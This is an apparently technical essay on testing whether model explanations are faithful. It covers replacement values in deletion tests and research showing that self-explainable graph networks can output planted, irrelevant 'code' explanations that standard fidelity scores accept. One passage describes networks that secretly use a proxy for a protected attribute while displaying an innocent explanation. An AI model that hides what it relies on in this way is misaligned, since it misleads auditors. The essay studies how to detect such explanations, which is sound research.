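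They also ran a version that keeps attention fixed at its values for the original text. In the usual version, the model redistributes its attention when words are missing. This difference resembles the one between silencing and deleting edges in a graph. A full description of a test on a language model therefore states whether attention is frozen, as well as which filler is used.

### Impossible shipments

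Replacing a yes-or-no column with its mean produces values that no real shipment has. In the freight data, 748 of the 5,964 shipments went to Nigeria, so the mean of the Nigeria column is about 0.13. Removing that column changes the entry for a shipment to Nigeria from 1 to 0.13. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated their deletion test with values drawn at random from each column, so that every yes-or-no entry stayed at 0 or 1.

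They removed the five features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest and recorded the absolute change in the predicted probability of air transport. The figures are averages over six models, in percentage points.

| Features removed | Means | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| Five at random | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Both explainers clearly beat random removal with either replacement. With random draws, SHAP also beat all 20 random orders for each of the six models in each of 20 repetitions. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the conclusion that SHAP and LIME find features the models use. SHAP's lead over LIME is less secure, since it shrank from 2.0 points to 1.4.

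Random draws can still produce unrealistic rows. If the evaluator draws each column separately, a shipment to Nigeria usually loses its only destination, and a shipment to Kenya may gain Nigeria as a second one. Treating all 38 country columns as one feature, and replacing them together with another shipment's destination, would avoid both problems but still allow odd combinations of destination, weight and product.

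### When the explainer and the test share a value

Many explainers, including Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, use their own replacement value. If the test uses the same value, the explainer has an advantage.

In the model 2*a* + *b*, Occlusion with zeros ranks *b* first, and Occlusion with means ranks *a* first. Each version wins the test that uses its own value:

| Occlusion's replacement | Top feature | Fidelity+ with zeros | Fidelity+ with means |
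|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | *b* | **3** | 0 |
| Means | *a* | 2 | **2** |

A benchmark that used only zeros would rank the first version higher, although both versions are exact and differ only in what they compare the input with.

An explainer's ranking also depends on the replacement value it uses itself. *VARSHAP* (2025) compared explainers on several models and on nine measures of faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. KernelSHAP had an average rank of 3.74 when it replaced masked features with samples from the data, and 4.86 when it replaced them with zeros. These averages don't isolate faithfulness, but they show that "KernelSHAP" in a results table can refer to two methods with noticeably different ranks.

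An explanation method can be designed around the same replacement value that a test uses. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains a language model's response by dividing up the change in its score when an end-of-text embedding replaces the words of the prompt. A deletion test with end-of-text tokens, like the one in the paper on attribution graphs, would therefore suit it better than one with whitespace. *Learn to Rank* (2026) goes further and trains an explainer for images directly on the deletion and insertion scores. Good results on those scores then show that the training worked, but they are little evidence of how the explainer would do with a different replacement value.

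An explainer that uses the same replacement value as the test doesn't always score best. Huang and Chan's test sets word embeddings to zero, and one of the explainers they tested, Value Zeroing, sets the model's internal representations of words to zero. Value Zeroing didn't have the best average score on either model, for removing words or for keeping them. The match is only partial, though, because zeroing a word inside the network isn't the same as zeroing its embedding at the start, and the test hides many words at once.

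An explainer and its test can fairly share a replacement value when the purpose of the explanation calls for it. If a lender explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved profile, the evaluator should use that profile too, because a test with zeros would make a different comparison. When the purpose doesn't settle the value, an evaluator can run each explainer with several values and score every version under all of them. If an explainer wins only when its own value matches the test's, the result shows that it computes what it was designed to compute. Winning under the other values as well is stronger evidence that it has found what the model relies on.

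## Tests on explanations known to be false

A damage test needs an explanation that is right to begin with, and on Tree-Grid even the planted motif may not have been. An evaluator can instead collect explanations that can't be right and count how many of them Fidelity+ and Fidelity- accept. Azzolin and colleagues ran this test in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*. They used self-explainable GNNs. With *e* for the detector that selects the explanation and *g* for the classifier that predicts from it, the network computes

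$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Azzolin and colleagues present these networks as a response to explainers applied after training, which can be unreliable. Their explanation is a step in the computation, but it can still be false, because the detector has access to the whole graph and the explanation doesn't show what the detector based its selection on.

### A code made of two nodes

Suppose each graph contains red and blue nodes with random edges between them, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red, and to class 0 otherwise. The detector compares the two counts and marks the green node for class 0 or the violet node for class 1. The classifier returns class 0 when it receives the green node and class 1 when it receives the violet one. If it receives neither, it gives each class a probability of 0.5.

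This network's predictions are always correct, but each explanation is a single node that appears in every graph and is irrelevant to the task. The detector computes the answer and then encodes it as one of two symbols. Swapping the symbols produces a second network with the same predictions and the opposite explanations.

The explanation is arguably true of the classifier, which responds only to the green and violet nodes. But it leaves out the red and blue nodes, which someone needs to know about to understand why a graph is in class 0.

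### Why training doesn't rule the code out

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a code can be an optimal solution for five designs of self-explainable GNN, including GSAT and SMGNN. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The true class is a fixed function of the graph.
- Every graph contains the same set of single nodes, one for each class, like the green and violet nodes.
- The detector gives each node either a score of 1 or a fixed low score.
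- The detector marks at least one node.

Under these assumptions, a detector can mark the node that stands for the true class, and a classifier can map that node back to the class. Together they can reach the lowest possible expected loss.

The proof for SMGNN shows why. SMGNN's loss is the sum of the classification error, a penalty proportional to the share of nodes marked, and a term that is lower when scores are clear-cut. The code makes no errors, its scores are clear-cut, and it marks one node, the fewest allowed. Take a graph with 30 red nodes, 20 blue ones, one green node and one violet node. If the penalty has weight λ, the code's penalty is λ/52. An explanation that guarantees class 0 whatever else the evaluator deletes must contain at least 20 red nodes, so its penalty is at least 20λ/52. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short, but it also gives the code a lower loss. CAL,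 another of the five designs, has no size penalty, so the code and an honest explanation have the same loss.

The theorem shows that the code is among the best solutions, but not that training will find it. It also assumes a detector powerful enough to work out the class by itself. A second theorem relaxes the condition that the same nodes occur in every graph. The code may instead use small subgraphs if they differ between classes, each graph contains at least one belonging to its class, and none is larger than the true explanation. The loss is then no higher than with the true explanation.

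### Counting rejections

For the test, Azzolin and colleagues prepared networks that predict accurately but give irrelevant explanations chosen in advance. They used GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, which always keeps a fixed share of the nodes, on four data sets:

- In the coloured graphs, the explanation was the green or the violet node.
- In MNISTsp, which turns images of handwritten digits into graphs, it was patches of background.
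- In MUTAG, it was the hydrogen atoms for mutagenic molecules and the carbon atoms for the others.
- In SST2P, a set of film reviews with one comma and one full stop added to each, it was one of those two marks.

Ten of the twelve combinations were within two percentage points of the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, and the other two were more accurate. The explanations are most clearly false in the coloured graphs. In MUTAG, carbon and hydrogen are about equally frequent in both classes, but the arrangement of the carbon atoms might still carry some information.

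Azzolin and colleagues then imagined an auditor who accepts or rejects each explanation. With a sufficiency score, the auditor rejects an explanation if any alteration that the score allows changes the predicted class. With a necessity score, the auditor rejects it if any allowed alteration leaves the class unchanged. For sufficiency, the share of *N* explanations rejected is

$$\text{Rejected} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_i} \mathbb{1}\left(c_i(A) \neq y_i\right)$$

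where $\mathcal{A}_i$ contains the altered graphs that the score allows for the *i*-th input. With two classes, a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also counts as a change. The share can range from 0 to 100%, and because every explanation here is false, the ideal is 100%. Fidelity+ and Fidelity- allow one altered graph each, while scores that alter graphs at random had 50 tries per explanation.

The table gives the percentage rejected, averaged over training runs. EST is a new score that Azzolin and colleagues propose. Robust Fidelity- removes random edges outside the explanation.

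| Data set | Network | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Robust Fidelity- | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 20 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 15 | 12 | 11 | 49 |
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 27 | 32 | 8 | 48 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 58 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 38 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| MNISTsp | DIR | 55 | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 5 | 59 | 72 | 96 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 5 | 21 | 70 | 94 |
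| MUTAG | DIR | 4 | 70 | 75 | 97 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 44 | 8 | 4 | 54 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 19 | 51 | 14 | 62 |
| SST2P | DIR | 9 | 50 | 5 | 49 |

On MUTAG, Fidelity+ accepted about 95% of the false explanations as necessary. This isn't surprising, since removing the carbon atoms from an organic molecule leaves little of it and is likely to change a network's prediction. Fidelity- rejected between 21% and 70% of the same explanations. On the coloured graphs, each score rejected less than a third of the false explanations, and the results for Fidelity- had a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs.

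### What a single removal misses

The graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes belongs to class 0, so its explanation is the green node. Keeping only that node leaves no red or blue nodes. The counts are then tied at zero, so the detector marks the green node again and the prediction stays at class 0. This gives a perfect Fidelity- score of 0.

If the evaluator removes the green node instead, the detector still finds more red nodes than blue, but the node it would mark is gone. The classifier receives neither symbol and returns 0.5, so Fidelity+ is 0.5, and the prediction has changed under the auditor's rule. The green node therefore passes as both sufficient and necessary, so requiring an explanation to pass both tests doesn't rule out this false one.

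Deleting all the red and blue nodes together hides the fault because it removes both sides of the comparison. If the evaluator deleted only 11 red nodes, 19 red and 20 blue nodes would remain, and the prediction would change to class 1.

Fidelity- does better on class 1 graphs. Keeping only the violet node also produces a tie, so the detector no longer marks violet and the prediction changes. With an ideal version of this network, the explanation would fail Fidelity- on every class 1 graph and pass on every class 0 graph. With the trained networks, it failed less often, perhaps because they don't apply the counting rule reliably to single-node graphs.

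Fidelity+ has a more basic problem with these networks. The classifier depends on the symbol, whether or not it is relevant to the task, so removing it disrupts the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues therefore consider necessity scores unsuitable for finding this fault. When Fidelity+ does reject a false explanation, as it did for 38% to 58% of those on MNISTsp, it is probably because the classifier happens to return the same class without the symbol.

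Deleting edges at random fails on the coloured graphs for a different reason. The class depends on the number of nodes of each colour, which deleting edges does not change.

### The extension sufficiency test

EST, the extension sufficiency test, considers every graph between the explanation and the full input. In the notation used for the other scores,

$$\text{EST}(S) = \max_{S \subseteq A \subseteq V} d\big(f(V), f(A)\big)$$

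where *d* measures the distance between two outputs. Low is good. Fidelity- looks only at the case *A* = *S*. In the general form that Azzolin, Longa and colleagues gave for such scores in 2025, EST replaces the average effect of the allowed changes with the worst one, and it allows any combination of deletions outside the explanation.

For the nitro group in nitrotoluene, an evaluator could test all 127 ways of deleting edges outside the explanation. But the coloured graph has 51 nodes outside the explanation, which gives more than two quadrillion subsets of nodes, not counting separate deletions of edges. Azzolin and colleagues therefore try a fixed number of random graphs, 50 in the main test, so EST takes about 50 times as many runs of the network as Fidelity-.

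EST rejected 94% to 100% of the false explanations on MNISTsp and MUTAG, but only about half on the coloured graphs. In the idealised network, an exhaustive search would reject every explanation except those for graphs with no blue nodes, but random sampling misses many of the graphs that would reveal the fault. Suppose each draw keeps each node outside the explanation independently with probability one half. With 30 red nodes and 20 blue, blue nodes outnumber red in about 6% of draws, so 50 draws almost always include such a case. With 35 red nodes and 15 blue, this happens in about 0.13% of draws, and 50 draws include a case only 6% of the time.

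When Azzolin and colleagues allowed more tries, EST's share kept rising and reached about 65%. The other scores either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%. EST's lead therefore comes partly from the kinds of graph it tries, not just from getting more tries than Fidelity-.

A score could also reject many false explanations by rejecting nearly everything. To check this, Azzolin and colleagues prepared networks whose explanations contained all the evidence needed: every red node for class 0, every blue node for class 1, or a digit with its immediate surroundings. EST rejected 1% to 7% of these. Fidelity- rejected 1% in five of the six combinations and 22% in the other. A sufficiency score that swaps in the surroundings of another graph rejected 35% to 93%, which casts doubt on its 99% rejection rate for false explanations on MNISTsp and MUTAG. But its rejections are defensible on the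 coloured graphs, because three red nodes don't guarantee class 0 if the swap brings in ten blue ones.

False explanations that look right to people are a harder case. Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corners of each digit image to reveal its class, then prepared networks that relied on the colour but marked only the digit as their explanation. Recolouring the corners could change the prediction to any other digit. The colour stands in for a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, whose use a company might want to conceal. Fidelity- rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 45% of GSAT's. EST rejected 51% and 54%, so its extra runs helped little here.

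If the search is exhaustive, EST accepts every prime implicant explanation and rejects any explanation if deleting something outside it can change the prediction. The green node is a minimal explanation of class 0, but it isn't a prime implicant. With only 50 draws, a pass means that 50 attempts to change the prediction failed.

EST can also reject a good explanation because of a single out-of-distribution graph, since it takes the worst case. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in exchange for catching deception. They also acknowledge that EST, like Fidelity-, can't detect padding.

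### False explanations that nobody planted

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations. The table gives percentages, and the descriptions come from inspecting individual runs.

| Data set and network | What the explanations marked | Accuracy | Rejected by Fidelity- | Rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs, SMGNN | Green and violet nodes, or nothing | 98.9 | 54.1 | 86.8 |
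| Coloured graphs, DIR | The violet node, or one blue node | 98.0 | 27.7 | 70.2 |
| Coloured graphs, GSAT | One red or one blue node | 100.0 | 12.0 | 59.3 |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | Background patches | 86.8 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| SST2P, DIR | Punctuation and words like "the" | 82.5 | 37.8 | 49.5 |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | The digit and some background | 94.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| SST2P, SMGNN | Emotional words | 83.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
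| SST2P, GSAT | The whole review | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fidelity- failed completely in some runs, which the averages do not show. In one run on the coloured graphs, SMGNN marked both the green and the violet node for class 0 and nothing for class 1. Fidelity- rejected none of the class 0 explanations, and EST rejected 99%. GSAT's explanations are less misleading because a single red node is related to the task, but they still omit that the network compared all the red nodes with all the blue ones. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues describe, Fidelity- rejected under 1% of these explanations and EST rejected 59%.

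These results don't show how common such explanations are in practice. DIR normally keeps half the nodes in the coloured graphs, and Azzolin and colleagues cut that to 1%. But they didn't change GSAT's settings, and GSAT still reduced its explanations to single nodes. The last three rows of the table show that ordinary training can also produce explanations that contain the relevant evidence, though users have no obvious way to ensure this.

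### Running the network on its own explanation

A self-explainable graph neural network may mark a different set of edges as important when it is given only the edges it first marked. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes this to message passing. The network scores an edge from the states of its two end nodes, and those states depend on the surrounding edges, so weakening some edges changes the scores of others. On BA-2Motifs, these changes mostly affect edges outside the planted motif.

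The paper suggests that a network learns a stable signal for some edges, while the scores of other edges depend on their surroundings. It therefore lowers any edge score that changes between the two passes. In the main experiment, this improved the overlap with known explanations for all 16 combinations of network and data set, by up to 3.9 percentage points. The paper infers the stable signals from how the scores behave, so they remain a hypothesis.

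Self-consistency has a direct connection to Fidelity-. If the detector marks clean sets and selects *S* again when it receives only *S*, then

$$f(S) = g(e(S)) = g(S) = f(V)$$

and Fidelity- must be zero. But the explanation can still be false. The green node is perfectly self-consistent, because the detector marks it again when it is alone. The same equation shows why an evaluator has to rerun the whole network, detector included. Handing *S* straight to the classifier only repeats the original calculation, and every explanation would get a perfect Fidelity-.

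A network can also become self-consistent by marking every edge as important. In the paper's results for GAT, an attention-based network, on the Mutagenicity molecules, explanations after ordinary training kept 89% of the total edge weight and had a Fidelity- of 0.37%. Training for self-consistency reduced Fidelity- to zero, but the explanations then kept 99.99% of the edge weight, and their overlap score against the known explanations fell from 92% to 82%.

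The paper reports Fidelity- but not Fidelity+, which it describes as especially unreliable for these networks. During training, the network learns to predict from its explanations, so the input for Fidelity- at least resembles its training inputs. The input for Fidelity+ is the complement of the explanation, which the part of the network that computes node states never received in training. The evaluator should also expect a large drop in a network that uses a code, so a high Fidelity+ is weak evidence for an explanation of such a network.

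### Explainers applied after training

An explainer applied to a finished model can't produce this fault in the same way, because the model doesn't use the explanation to make its prediction. Suppose an ordinary GNN compares the red and blue counts directly, and an explainer marks the green node in the graph with 30 red nodes and 20 blue. Keeping only the green node still produces a tie and class 0, so Fidelity- is still 0. Removing it leaves 30 red nodes and 20 blue, so the prediction doesn't change and Fidelity+ is 0, compared with 0.5 in the self-explainable network.

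So the weakness of Fidelity- carries over, but that of Fidelity+ largely doesn't. A Fidelity+ of 0 still can't prove that an explanation is false, because feature A in the OR model is a correct explanation and also scores 0 on both measures. EST separates the two cases because every input that contains A gives the same output, while the green node fails once the evaluator keeps enough blue nodes and deletes enough red ones.

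Learned explainers such as PGExplainer come closer to the original problem, because they can adapt their choice of edges to the prediction and training rewards them when those edges preserve it. But the model they explain is already fixed and wasn't trained to interpret the edges as a code, so the explainer has to find fragments that happen to trigger the right class. Hase and colleagues found that such fragments are easy to come by in text models that haven't been trained on masked inputs. Nobody has measured how often learned graph explainers exploit them, and this can't be inferred from the rejection rates for self-explainable networks.

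The result applies more directly to other models that select their evidence before they predict. Azzolin and colleagues point to similar failures in text models that pick out a rationale and answer from it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are standard scores for these models. They also argue that a node classifier could use the same code if each node's class depended on the colours of its neighbours. In a May 2026 seminar, they extended the argument to graph transformers, which rely on attention, and to large pretrained graph models. Their published experiments cover only GNNs that classify whole graphs.
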